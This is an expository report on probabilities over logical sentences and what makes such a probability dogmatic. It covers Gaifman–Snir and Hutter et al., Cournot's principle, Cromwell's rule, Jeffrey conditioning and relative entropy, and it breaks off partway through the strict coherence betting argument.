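# Dogmatic probabilities: giving zero to sentences that could be true

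## Sentences, models and degrees of belief

A probability on sentences is a function that assigns each sentence of a formal language a number from 0 to 1, representing a reasoner's degree of belief that the sentence is true. Textbook probability theory assigns numbers to events, which it treats as sets of outcomes. Sentences have more structure than sets. "Raven 1 is black" and "all ravens are black" differ in logical form, and assigning probabilities to sentences lets us ask how belief in a general law should change with belief in its instances. A self-contradictory sentence should plainly get probability zero, but a probability is dogmatic if it gives zero to some sentence that could be true, since no later evidence can then raise that sentence's probability by the usual rule for learning.

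Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with the first programme of this kind. Carnap's small languages had a list of names and finitely many one-place predicates, such as "is black", but no words for "all" or "some", so nobody could state a general law in them. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, moved to full first-order languages, which do have "all" and "some". Scott and Krauss (1966) extended the theory to infinitely long formulas. Howson (2009), in *Can logic be combined with probability?*, calls this work of the 1960s seminal. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, give the fullest modern treatment of assigning zero to sentences that could be true.

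### A language for ravens

Suppose the ravens are numbered. The alphabet of the language, meaning its non-logical symbols, consists of the constants 1, 2, 3 and so on, each naming a raven, and one predicate, B, for "is black". The language also has the logical symbols of any first-order language: variables, the equality sign, ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is).

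A closed term is an expression without free variables that names an object. In the raven language, the constants are the only closed terms. If the alphabet also had a function symbol S for "the next raven after", then S(1) and S(S(1)) would be closed terms too. A sentence is a formula without free variables. B(1), B(1) ∧ ¬B(2) and ∀x B(x) are sentences, but B(x) is not, because it has no truth value until x has a value.

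Whether a sentence is true depends on what its symbols mean. An interpretation (Gaifman and Snir prefer "world") consists of a domain of objects together with a meaning for every symbol: an object for each constant, and for B the set of objects that count as black. It makes each sentence true or false. Here are three interpretations of the raven language:

- *All black.* The domain is the positive integers, each numeral names its own number, and B holds of everything. ∀x B(x) is true.
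- *One exception.* Everything is as before, except that B fails for 7. B(7) and ∀x B(x) are false, and every other B(n) is true.
- *A nameless exception.* The domain has one extra object that no constant names, and B holds of everything but that object. Now B(1), B(2), B(3) and all the rest are true, and ∀x B(x) is false.

First-order logic allows the nameless raven, and much of the later theory depends on it.

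A model of a sentence is an interpretation in which the sentence is true. A sentence is satisfiable if it has at least one model, and valid if every interpretation is a model of it. B(1) is satisfiable but not valid. The sentence ∀x B(x) → B(7) is valid, and ∀x B(x) ∧ ¬B(7) is unsatisfiable. One sentence implies another when every model of the first is also a model of the second. These definitions concern only logical possibility, so a physically implausible sentence can still be satisfiable.

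Validity also depends on which interpretations one admits. Hutter and colleagues admit all of them. Gaifman and Snir build arithmetic into the language, take the natural numbers as the domain of every world and give the arithmetical symbols their standard meaning. Their worlds therefore differ only in how they interpret "empirical" symbols such as B. By their standard every truth of arithmetic is valid, and no raven can be nameless, because every number has a numeral. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) write the class of admissible models into the axioms, which makes it clear that the class has to be chosen. Below, "valid" means true in every interpretation unless stated otherwise.

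### The axioms

Hutter and colleagues define a probability on sentences as a non-negative function μ with two properties:

1. *Validity.* If φ is valid, then μ(φ) = 1.
2. *Additivity.* If φ and ψ cannot both be true, that is, if ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is valid, then μ(φ ∨ ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(ψ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the same conditions for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. It also explains that additivity for two sentences at a time is enough because formulas have finite length, so no sentence is an infinite disjunction.

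A sentence φ and its negation cannot both be true, and φ ∨ ¬φ is valid, so μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) = 1. No sentence can therefore have probability greater than 1. Every unsatisfiable sentence has probability 0, because its negation is valid and has probability 1.

Now suppose φ implies ψ. Then φ and ¬ψ cannot both be true, and additivity gives

μ(φ ∨ ¬ψ) = μ(φ) + μ(¬ψ) = μ(φ) + 1 − μ(ψ).

The left-hand side is at most 1, so μ(φ) ≤ μ(ψ). A sentence is therefore never more probable than anything it implies. In particular, ∀x B(x) is never more probable than B(1) ∧ … ∧ B(n), however large n is, and logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability. This standard is very hard for an actual reasoner to meet, because a theorem of logic must have probability 1 from the start, even if its proof is a thousand pages long and nobody has found it.

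The axioms require every unsatisfiable sentence to have probability 0, but they also allow satisfiable sentences to have probability 0. In an extreme case, every sentence true in a single chosen interpretation gets 1 and every sentence false in it gets 0, which satisfies both axioms. Scott and Krauss regard ordinary logic as this special case of probability logic, in which every probability is 0 or 1.

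### Four cases and their weights

Two sentences, B(1) and B(2), divide the possibilities into four cases, exactly one of which must hold. Give each case a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to 1:

| Case | Weight |
|---|---|
| B(1) ∧ B(2): both black | 0.4 |
| B(1) ∧ ¬B(2): only raven 1 black | 0.2 |
| ¬B(1) ∧ B(2): only raven 2 black | 0.1 |
| ¬B(1) ∧ ¬B(2): neither black | 0.3 |

The probability of any sentence built from B(1) and B(2) is the sum of the probabilities of the cases in which it is true. So μ(B(1)) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and μ(B(2)) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. "At least one is black" has probability 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. The conditional B(1) → B(2) is false only when raven 1 alone is black, so its probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

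The probabilities of B(1) and B(2) do not determine the probability of their conjunction. Changing the four weights, from the top, to 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 leaves B(1) at 0.6 and B(2) at 0.5, but lowers the probability of "both black" from 0.4 to 0.3. Unlike probabilities, the truth values of a sentence's parts always determine the truth value of the whole.

With n sentences there are 2ⁿ cases, and any unsatisfiable case must have weight zero. Adding ∀x B(x) to the original table splits only the top case, because the sentence is incompatible with every case that has a non-black raven. If 0.1 of the top case's 0.4 goes to "all ravens are black" and 0.3 to "ravens 1 and 2 are black, but some raven is not", then μ(∀x B(x)) = 0.1.

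One can continue this way through a list of all the sentences in the language, provided the alphabet is countable. Hutter and colleagues prove that the result is a probability on sentences as long as the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, unsatisfiable cases get weight 0, and each case's weight equals the sum of the weights of the two cases it splits into. They also prove that every probability on sentences arises in this way. A computer could not follow this procedure, since no algorithm decides in general whether a sentence is satisfiable.

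### Weight on interpretations

A single path through all these splits, after infinitely many steps, gives every sentence of the language a truth value. These truth values are all that sentences can express about an interpretation. This suggests a second way to view the same function, as weight placed on whole interpretations.

Weights on interpretations translate directly into degrees of belief in sentences. Suppose a total weight of 1 is spread over interpretations, and let μ(φ) be the weight on the models of φ. The two axioms hold because valid sentences get weight 1 and sentences that cannot both be true have no models in common. For example, suppose the weights are 0.5 on the all-black interpretation above, 0.3 on the one where raven 7 is the exception, and 0.2 on the one where the exception is a raven without a name. Then B(7) gets 0.7 and ∀x B(x) gets 0.5. The conjunction B(1) ∧ … ∧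 B(n) gets 0.7 for every n ≥ 7. It never falls to 0.5, because the nameless raven makes ∀x B(x) false without making any instance B(k) false.

The other direction, from μ to weights for sets of interpretations, takes more work. These sets include some that no single sentence picks out, such as the set of interpretations in which B(1), B(2), B(3) and so on are all true. To cover such sets, the weights must be countably additive, meaning that the weight of the union of an infinite list of non-overlapping sets must equal the sum of their weights. The axioms guarantee this only for finitely many sets. Some philosophers doubt that countable additivity has any good justification as a general principle, so having to assume it would be awkward.

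Hutter and colleagues show that countable additivity does not have to be assumed separately. Their argument uses the compactness theorem, which says that if every finite part of a set of sentences has a model, the whole set has a model. Countable additivity comes down to the requirement that if sets of interpretations shrink step by step until nothing belongs to all of them, their weights shrink to 0. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be sentences, each of which implies the one before, and suppose that no interpretation makes all of them true. By compactness, some finite part of the list has no model. The last sentence in that part implies the others, so it has no model either. It and every later sentence therefore get weight 0, which meets the requirement. Carathéodory's extension theorem then extends the weights in exactly one way from the sets that sentences pick out to all the sets one can build from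 these by countable unions and complements.

For a countable alphabet, assigning probabilities to sentences is equivalent to putting a probability measure on interpretations. The degree of belief in φ is the total probability of the interpretations in which φ is true.

Compactness fails if one fixes the domain as Gaifman and Snir do. Any finite number of the instances B(n) is compatible with a non-black raven, but the complete list is not, because every raven now has a name. Gaifman and Snir therefore add an axiom, the Gaifman condition, which sets the probability of "all x are F" equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n named objects are all F. With this axiom, every probability on sentences again determines a unique measure on worlds.

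Validity and additivity do not entail the Gaifman condition even when the domain is fixed, although Mercier and colleagues maintain that they do. For a counterexample, let world n be the world in which raven n alone is not black. A sentence gets probability 1 if it holds in a large set of these worlds and 0 otherwise, where a non-principal ultrafilter determines which sets are large. (An ultrafilter of this kind counts exactly one of each set and its complement as large, counts the overlap of two large sets as large, and never counts a finite set as large.) Both axioms hold, but "some raven is not black" gets 1 while "raven n is not black" gets 0 for every n, so the Gaifman condition fails.

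Hutter and colleagues use higher-order logic, which also has quantifiers over properties and functions, as in "raven 2 has every property that raven 1 has". They adopt the semantics of the logician Leon Henkin, in which these quantifiers may range over only some of the properties, and compactness still holds. They say most of their theory works in any logic with compactness. First-order terms are therefore enough for this report.

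### Conditioning on evidence

A reasoner learns by conditioning. For a sentence ψ with μ(ψ) > 0, the conditional probability of φ given ψ is

μ(φ | ψ) = μ(φ ∧ ψ) / μ(ψ).

The function μ held before the evidence is the prior, and μ(· | ψ) is the posterior. Conditioning on ψ deletes every case in which ψ is false and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1. If the reasoner in the table's example learns that raven 1 is black, the two cases with weights 0.4 and 0.2 remain, and dividing by their sum, 0.6, turns them into 2/3 and 1/3. Belief that raven 2 is black rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and belief that all ravens are black rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.6, or 1/6. If raven 2 then turns out to be black as well, belief that all ravens are black rises to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4.

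The posterior satisfies the same axioms as the prior, so the reasoner can condition repeatedly, and the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final probabilities. Gaifman and Snir model inquiry as a long series of such steps. At each stage the reasoner learns whether one more sentence is true, usually a simple one like B(n), and conditions on the conjunction of everything found so far. The hypothesis is usually more complex, often a universal sentence that no single observation could establish.

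The formula is undefined when μ(ψ) = 0, because it would divide by zero. A reasoner who has given ψ probability zero and then learns that ψ is true therefore has no posterior. Some logicians avoid this problem by taking conditional probability as the basic notion and giving it its own axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this approach.

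## What makes a probability dogmatic

Conditioning redistributes weight but never creates it. Suppose μ(φ) = 0. Because φ ∧ ψ implies φ, it has probability 0 as well, so for any evidence ψ with positive probability

μ(φ | ψ) = μ(φ ∧ ψ) / μ(ψ) = 0.

Giving a sentence φ probability zero is harmless if φ contradicts itself. If φ could be true, the zero represents what Gaifman and Snir call "a certain dogmatism", an a priori commitment "that no evidence can alter". They allow that the reasoner may still replace the initial probability with a different one, but conditioning never does this.

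A probability on sentences is dogmatic if it gives zero to at least one satisfiable sentence. Someone who gives "all ravens are black" a probability of one in a billion is sceptical rather than dogmatic, because evidence a billion times more likely if the sentence is true than if it is false would raise the probability to about 1/2.

Whether a probability is dogmatic depends on which interpretations we admit, a choice described in the previous section. If the symbol + may mean anything, then "1 + 1 = 3" is satisfiable, and giving it zero is technically dogmatic. In Gaifman and Snir's worlds, which fix the meaning of +, the same sentence has no model and must get zero.

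### Only valid sentences get probability 1

A probability μ is strongly non-dogmatic if μ(φ) > 0 for every satisfiable sentence φ. Equivalently, μ(φ) = 1 only for valid φ, because μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) = 1. Hutter and colleagues call this property "strongly Cournot", and they also study a weaker Cournot condition that covers only sentences with a separating model.

- Suppose μ is strongly non-dogmatic and μ(φ) = 1. Then μ(¬φ) = 0, so ¬φ has no model, which means that φ is true in every interpretation.
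- Suppose only valid sentences get 1, and let φ be satisfiable. Then ¬φ is false somewhere, so it is not valid, and μ(¬φ) < 1. Hence μ(φ) = 1 − μ(¬φ) > 0.

A probability is therefore dogmatic if it gives 1 to any sentence that logic does not guarantee. The earlier example with weight on three interpretations (all ravens black, raven 7 the exception, a nameless exception) is dogmatic because B(1) is true in all three, so it gets probability 1, and ¬B(1) gets 0 although it is satisfiable. The same problem arises with any finite number of interpretations. The sentences "raven 1 is not black", "raven 2 is the first that is not black", "raven 3 is the first that is not black" and so on are all satisfiable, but no two can be true together. Weight on k interpretations can therefore give positive probability to at most k of them, and the rest get 0.

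Hutter and colleagues also give a test using the cases from the previous section, which split each time one considers a new sentence. A probability is strongly non-dogmatic exactly when every satisfiable case has positive weight at every stage. It fails the test if a case splits into two satisfiable cases and one of them receives all the weight.

### Cournot's principle

Cournot's principle, named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician and economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot, holds that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is zero or very small. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, a history of the ideas behind the modern axioms of probability, trace it back to Jacob Bernoulli, who in 1713 treated very high probability as "moral certainty". In 1843 Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which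 is mathematically possible but physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small. He also held that probability theory has empirical meaning only because it rules out such events. Émile Borel, Paul Lévy and Andrei Kolmogorov accepted the principle in a strong form that applies to a single trial. In a weaker form, the principle is only that improbable events happen rarely in a long series of trials.

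The obvious objection is that improbable things happen all the time. Shafer (2026) points out that some ticket wins every lottery, and that every possible outcome has probability zero under a continuous distribution. Requiring the event to be singled out in advance does not fully answer the objection, since one could single out every ticket in advance.

However, the objection fails for sentences of probability zero. A countable alphabet yields only countably many sentences. The set of models of each zero-probability sentence has weight 0, so by countable additivity the union of these sets also has weight 0. A reasoner therefore assigns probability 1 to all of these sentences being false. The argument doesn't apply to infinite sequences of coin tosses, because there are uncountably many of them and most have no sentence that describes them.

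Hutter and colleagues start from the principle that an event of probability zero cannot happen, which implies that an event that can happen must have positive probability. They then replace "event" with "sentence" and "can happen" with "has a model" to get strong non-dogmatism, which requires every sentence that has a model to have positive probability.

The second substitution goes well beyond Cournot. The balanced cone is logically possible, and Cournot used it as the standard example of an event whose probability is vanishingly small. In Cournot's terms, the reversed principle requires positive probability only for what is *physically* possible. The two ideas also treat small probabilities differently. Borel thought a probability of 10⁻⁶ negligible on the human scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ negligible on the cosmic scale, whereas any positive probability, however small, satisfies strong non-dogmatism.

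Cournot's principle also narrows the choice of probability more than strong non-dogmatism does. *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024) reformulates the principle for events of probability close to 1 and proves that at most one probability measure can be related to a given experiment, whereas infinitely many probabilities are strongly non-dogmatic. The better argument for non-dogmatism, which Hutter and colleagues also give, is that a reasoner who assigns a sentence probability zero cannot learn by conditioning that it is true.

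### Cromwell's rule and regularity

A similar idea in statistics is Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's name for the advice to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically true or false. The name alludes to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be wrong. Lindley would give a small probability, perhaps one in a million, to the moon's being made of green cheese, because someone who gave it zero would remain unconvinced even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

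Cromwell's rule is practical advice about the events or hypotheses a statistician is considering. Anyone with a short list of hypotheses can follow it by giving each one a small positive probability. Strong non-dogmatism is instead a property of a function on all the sentences of a fixed language. Because there are infinitely many sentences, with logical relations among them, it takes a proof to show that any function has this property.

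Philosophers discuss regularity, the principle that whatever is possible should have positive probability. They usually state it for propositions, which many of them treat as sets of possible worlds, without reference to any language. The two requirements come apart in both directions:

- *A satisfiable sentence can express something impossible.* Let B mean "is black all over" and W "is white all over". No raven can be both, but B(1) ∧ W(1) is satisfiable, because to logic B and W are just two predicates. Strong non-dogmatism requires a positive probability here and regularity does not.
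- *A possible proposition may have no sentence.* Consider every way in which infinitely many ravens could be coloured black or not black. There are uncountably many such patterns, and they exclude one another. At most two can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. A regular probability with ordinary real numbers as values is therefore out of reach, but the argument does not touch sentences, since there are only countably many of them.

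A later section takes up the dispute over whether regularity is a sound principle. Strong non-dogmatism requires less than regularity and so avoids the counting problem, but it depends on the alphabet. Adding W to a language that had only B creates new satisfiable sentences, and a probability that was strongly non-dogmatic on the old language may give some of them zero when it is extended to the new one.

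### A probability with no avoidable zeros

Hutter and colleagues prove that a strongly non-dogmatic probability exists for every countable alphabet. The construction has four steps.

1. List the satisfiable sentences. Each sentence is a finite string of symbols from a countable stock, so all of them fit into one infinite list. Strike out those without a model and call the rest χ₁, χ₂, χ₃, and so on.
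2. For each i, pick one interpretation Iᵢ in which χᵢ is true.
3. Give Iᵢ the weight 1/(i(i+1)). If the same interpretation turns up more than once, add its weights together.
4. Let μ(φ) be the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which φ is true.

The first few weights are these:

| i | Weight of Iᵢ | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 4/5 |
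| 5 | 1/30 | 5/6 |

The pattern in the last column continues because 1/(i(i+1)) = 1/i − 1/(i+1). When one adds the first n weights, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/n − 1/(n+1)) = 1 − 1/(n+1).

This tends to 1 as n grows, so the weights sum to 1, and weights on interpretations that sum to 1 always yield a probability on sentences. This probability is strongly non-dogmatic because every satisfiable φ is on the list. If φ is χₖ, then φ is true in Iₖ, and μ(φ) is at least 1/(k(k+1)). The thousandth sentence has probability at least 1/1,001,000, which is close to Lindley's one in a million. Its probability may well be higher, since other interpretations on the list may also make it true.

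Nothing in the proof depends on these particular weights. The series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … would serve equally well. Nor does anything in logic determine the order of the list or the choice of models, yet both affect the values of μ. Suppose the list for the raven language begins like this:

| Sentence | Chosen model | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| B(1) | all ravens black | 1/2 |
| ¬B(1) | only raven 1 not black | 1/6 |
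| ∀x B(x) | all ravens black | 1/12 |
| ∃x ¬B(x) | only raven 7 not black | 1/20 |

The law ∀x B(x) gets 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12 from these four rows. The rest of the list can add at most 1/5, so μ(∀x B(x)) is between 7/12 and 47/60, or roughly 0.58 and 0.78. If we reorder the four sentences as ∃x ¬B(x), ∀x B(x), B(1), ¬B(1) and keep the same model for each, the law gets only 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 from them, and its probability can't exceed 9/20. The order of these four sentences therefore determines whether a reasoner starts out thinking the law more likely true than false.

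Strong non-dogmatism thus rules out certain mistakes but doesn't determine what a reasonable prior would be. A computer also can't carry out the construction, because step 1, like the earlier splitting of cases, requires deciding which sentences are satisfiable. The same construction works for Gaifman and Snir's worlds if we list the sentences true in at least one of those worlds and pick the models from those worlds.

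### Where a zero comes from

A reasoner who starts with a strongly non-dogmatic prior and learns that raven 1 is black will give ¬B(1) probability zero from then on. The posterior technically meets the definition of dogmatic, but nobody would call this reasoner dogmatic, so the source of a zero also matters.

Some zeros come from logic. B(1) ∧ ¬B(1) has no model, and the axioms leave no choice about it.

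Other zeros follow from evidence or from axioms that the reasoner has accepted. For example, ¬B(1) gets zero once raven 1 has turned out black. Gaifman and Snir allow for accepted axioms by letting a probability presuppose a background theory, a consistent set of sentences that all get probability 1. In their roulette example, the theory includes the sentence that no spin gives a number above 36. "The fifth spin gives 50" is satisfiable, but it gets zero because it contradicts the theory. The sentence "1 + 1 = 3" also gets zero this way if one admits every interpretation and then adopts the axioms of arithmetic.

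A prior can also assign zero to a sentence without support from logic, evidence or an accepted axiom. The word "dogmatic" is meant to describe only this fault. In the earlier four-case table, the case "ravens 1 and 2 are both black" had weight 0.4, of which 0.1 went to "all ravens are black". A reasoner could have given all 0.4 to "ravens 1 and 2 are black, but some raven is not". The universal law would then have had probability zero before anyone had seen a raven of another colour.

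Evidence accounts for a sentence's zero probability exactly when the sentence contradicts that evidence. Let ξ be a strongly non-dogmatic prior and ψ the conjunction of everything accepted so far. Since ξ(φ | ψ) = ξ(φ ∧ ψ)/ξ(ψ), the posterior of φ is zero exactly when φ ∧ ψ has no model.

Hutter and colleagues consider it just as important to allow zeros in the posterior as to avoid them in the prior, though they make this point about their weaker Cournot condition. Suppose a knowledge base gives probability 1 to each of φ₁, …, φₙ. Any case in which some φᵢ is false then has probability 0. The posterior that meets these constraints and stays closest to the prior ξ, as measured by relative entropy (a standard measure of how far one probability departs from another), is ξ conditioned on φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ in the ordinary way. Forbidding zeros in the posterior would therefore stop the reasoner from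 accepting any evidence as certain.

To tell an accepted axiom from an unsupported zero, one has to ask how the reasoner became certain, because the probability function can be the same in both cases. A reasoner who wants to rule out "all ravens are black" can declare "some raven is not black" an axiom. The resulting function is the same as if someone had seen a white raven and learned only that some raven is not black. A useful restraint, suggested by Hutter and colleagues, is to give probability 1 to a mathematical axiom such as "there are infinitely many natural numbers", but only a probability extremely close to 1 to an empirical fact such as "all electrons have the same charge".

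### More and less dogmatic

A probability Q is at least as dogmatic as a probability P if Q gives zero to every sentence to which P gives zero. Every probability is at least as dogmatic as a strongly non-dogmatic one. A posterior is always at least as dogmatic as its prior, because conditioning keeps old zeros and may add new ones. By contrast, P and Q are each at least as dogmatic as their mixture ½P + ½Q, which gives zero to a sentence only if both P and Q do.

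Comparing two priors sentence by sentence can miss a deep disagreement. Suppose two reasoners agree that the numbered ravens are the only objects. Both treat the ravens' colours as independent, but the first reasoner's prior, P, gives each raven probability 1/2 of being black, while the second's, Q, gives it 2/3. In the plain raven language, P and Q give zero to exactly the same sentences. This is because both reasoners are certain that infinitely many ravens are black and infinitely many are not. Given that, whether a sentence is true depends only on the colours of the finitely many ravens it names, and both priors give every finite pattern of colours a positive probability. Yet by the law of large numbers, P gives probability 1 to the set of worlds in which the proportion of black ravens tends to 1/2, and Q gives that set probability 0.

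Gaifman and Snir therefore use a stronger relation from measure theory. Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if Q gives zero to every measurable set of worlds to which P gives zero, whether or not a sentence defines that set. They show that one can also check this with infinite sequences of quantifier-free sentences. Whenever P's values along a sequence come arbitrarily close to 0, Q's values must too. The two reasoners' priors fail this test on the sentences "more than 7/12 of the first n ravens are black". Each sentence has positive probability under both priors, but as n grows, P's values tend to 0 and Q's tend to 1.

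If the language contains arithmetic, as Gaifman and Snir's does, it can express counting and limits, so "The proportion of black ravens tends to 1/2" is a single sentence, to which P and Q give different probabilities. More generally, Gaifman and Snir prove that if P and Q are both definable, and Q gives zero to every sentence to which P gives zero, then Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. A probability is definable if formulas of arithmetic can specify its values on quantifier-free sentences to any desired accuracy.

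When Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P, the proof constructs a sentence to which P gives zero and Q does not. In this case, there are a δ > 0 and quantifier-free sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … such that P(φᵢ) < 1/2ⁱ and Q(φᵢ) ≥ δ for every i. Since P and Q are definable, a formula of arithmetic can describe such a sequence, and so there is a sentence σ expressing that infinitely many of the φᵢ are true. For any n, σ requires some φᵢ with i ≥ n to be true, so P(σ) is at most 1/2ⁿ + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + …, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. Hence P(σ) = 0. But Q(σ) is at least δ, because for every n the probability under Q that some φᵢ with i ≥ n is true is at least δ. For computable probabilities, it is enough to compare P and Q on sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that …", where any further quantifiers range only up to some stated bound.

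Without definability, the two notions can differ even in this rich language. Let P be a strongly non-dogmatic probability built by the list construction on Gaifman and Snir's worlds. There are uncountably many worlds, and P puts weight on only countably many, so it leaves out some world w. Let Q give half its weight to w and distribute the other half as P does. P and Q are both positive on every satisfiable sentence, so neither is more dogmatic than the other. But P gives probability 0 to the set containing only w, while Q gives it 1/2.

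Gaifman and Snir call two probabilities compatible if each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. Suppose two reasoners with compatible priors learn the truth values of the same sentences one by one, and these sentences are enough to tell any two worlds apart. Then, with probability 1, the largest gap between their conditional probabilities, over all sentences of the language, shrinks to zero. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and the probability 1 is calculated from the reasoners' own priors. Gaifman and Snir therefore call the result an "inner justification", which does not show that either prior was good. The priors 1/2 and 2/3 are not compatible, and however many ravens the two reasoners see, one still gives the next raven a probability of 1/2 of being black, and the other 2/3.

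## What a probability of zero costs a reasoner

As the previous section showed, conditioning cannot raise a sentence's probability from zero, however much evidence arrives, but it can raise a very small one. Conditioning multiplies the odds on a hypothesis, μ(φ)/μ(¬φ), by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if φ is true divided by its probability if φ is false. Suppose every observation is twice as likely if φ is true as if it is false, whatever came before. After n observations, a reasoner who started φ at one in a million has odds of 2ⁿ to 999,999, while one who started it at zero still has odds of zero.

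| Observations | Prior of one in a million | Prior of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0 |

After ten observations the two reasoners still look much alike. After thirty, one is nearly certain of φ, while the other still gives it probability zero.

The second reasoner may get no sign of the problem. A prior can give zero to a hypothesis while giving positive probability to every finite run of observations that the hypothesis predicts. For example, the prior in the previous section that treated ravens as independent, each with probability 1/2 of being black, gives zero to "all ravens are black" but positive probability to every finite run of black ravens. The reasoner can then keep conditioning forever without meeting a contradiction or an undefined quantity.

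### Evidence that had probability zero

Giving probability zero to something observable can cause a more obvious failure. Suppose a reasoner is certain that all ravens are black and then sees that raven 7 is white. Conditioning on evidence that had probability zero is undefined, so the reasoner has no posterior for any sentence in the language, even those unrelated to ravens.

Bayesians model learning as the updating of probabilities. Earman argues in *Believing the Unbelievable* that they cannot ignore the case where someone learns a fact to which they had given probability zero, because this does happen. But the reasoner has no motive to prepare for it, because they are certain that every sentence with probability zero is false.

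### Uncertain evidence

Perhaps the trouble comes from treating evidence as certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for experiences that change some probabilities without making anything certain. Let ψ₁, …, ψₖ be sentences of which exactly one must be true, and suppose an experience gives them new probabilities q₁, …, qₖ. If the experience bears on other sentences only through these, the new probability of any φ is

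μ_new(φ) = μ(φ | ψ₁)q₁ + … + μ(φ | ψₖ)qₖ.

In the four-case table of the first section, B(1) had probability 0.6, B(2) had 0.5 and "all ravens are black" had 0.1. A glimpse of raven 1 at dusk raises B(1) to 0.9 and leaves the probabilities conditional on B(1) and ¬B(1) unchanged. B(2) had probability 2/3 given B(1) and 1/4 given ¬B(1), so it rises to 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.625. "All ravens are black" had probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 given B(1) and 0 given ¬B(1), so it rises to 1/6 × 0.9 = 0.15.

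If the law had started at zero, both of its conditional probabilities would have been zero, and so would the sum. Jeffrey's rule also fails if the experience raises one of the ψᵢ from probability zero to a positive value, because μ(φ | ψᵢ) is then undefined. As Earman points out, one cannot just drop that term, because the rule would then give ψᵢ a new probability of zero, contradicting the positive value the experience gave it.

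The rule does have one advantage over ordinary conditioning, because it creates no new zeros if every qᵢ is strictly between 0 and 1. A reasoner could therefore start with no avoidable zeros and avoid becoming certain of anything. Earman compares this to making observations by candlelight. He considers it a virtue to allow for uncertain evidence, but thinks that requiring all evidence to be uncertain looks self-serving unless one can show that nobody is ever entitled to certainty.

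### Relative entropy

Updating by minimum relative entropy, which the previous section used for certain evidence, applies to a wider range of constraints. A knowledge base might require one sentence to have probability 0.3 and another 0.8, for example, and the reasoner then adopts the probability that meets these requirements while staying closest to the prior ξ. For a finite list of cases c, exactly one of which must hold, the relative entropy of μ with respect to ξ is

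Σ μ(c) log(μ(c)/ξ(c)).

Hutter and colleagues define it for all sentences as the limit of this sum as the cases split more and more finely. A case contributes nothing if μ gives it zero, and infinity if ξ gives it zero but μ doesn't.

Suppose a trusted source requires φ to have probability 0.01. With natural logarithms and just the two cases φ and ¬φ, the distance from the prior is:

| Prior probability of φ | Relative entropy of moving φ to 0.01 |
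|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.22 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2.25 |
| 0 | infinite |

If φ has a prior of zero, every probability that meets the requirement is infinitely far from the prior, so the principle gives no reason to prefer one to another. Even a prior of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would put some of them at a finite distance.

If the requirements concern other sentences, a solution may exist, but φ stays at zero. Hutter and colleagues show that the closest probability rescales the prior by a constant factor within each case that the constrained sentences define. This has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, with the new probabilities of the cases as the qᵢ. If the prior is strongly non-dogmatic, the result gives positive probability to every sentence that can have it under the requirements.

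### Decisions and stakes

A probability of zero also affects a reasoner's decisions. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the products and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose insurance against φ costs £100 and would cover a loss of £L, and money is all that matters. The reasoner should buy the insurance if μ(φ) × L is more than 100. If μ(φ) is one in a million, it should buy when the loss exceeds £100 million, but if μ(φ) is zero, no finite loss is large enough to justify buying.

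Such a reasoner can't learn from evidence for φ and wouldn't pay anything to look for it. Information is worth buying only if some result might lead to a better choice, and the reasoner is certain that no result will make φ credible.

### The betting argument for strict coherence

Many philosophers have tried to show that giving probability zero to a real possibility is irrational, whatever the reasoner later observes. The best-known attempt extends the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to Frank Ramsey. If a reasoner's degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, and the reasoner treats them as fair betting odds, some set of bets at those odds loses money however things turn out. Degrees of belief that avoid this are called coherent.

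In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny asked for more. Betting odds are strictly coherent if they also rule out any set of bets that might lose and cannot win. Shimony simply wrote "coherence" and Kemeny "strict fairness", according to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968). The present name is Carnap's. For a single sentence φ that has a model, the argument has four premises:

1. *Beliefs and bets.* A degree of belief p in φ makes it acceptable to buy or sell, for £p, a bet that pays £1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false.
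2. *The price.* If μ(φ) = 0, it is therefore acceptable to sell this bet for nothing.
3. *The possible loss.* Since φ could be true, the seller might have to pay out £1. If φ is false, the seller gains nothing.
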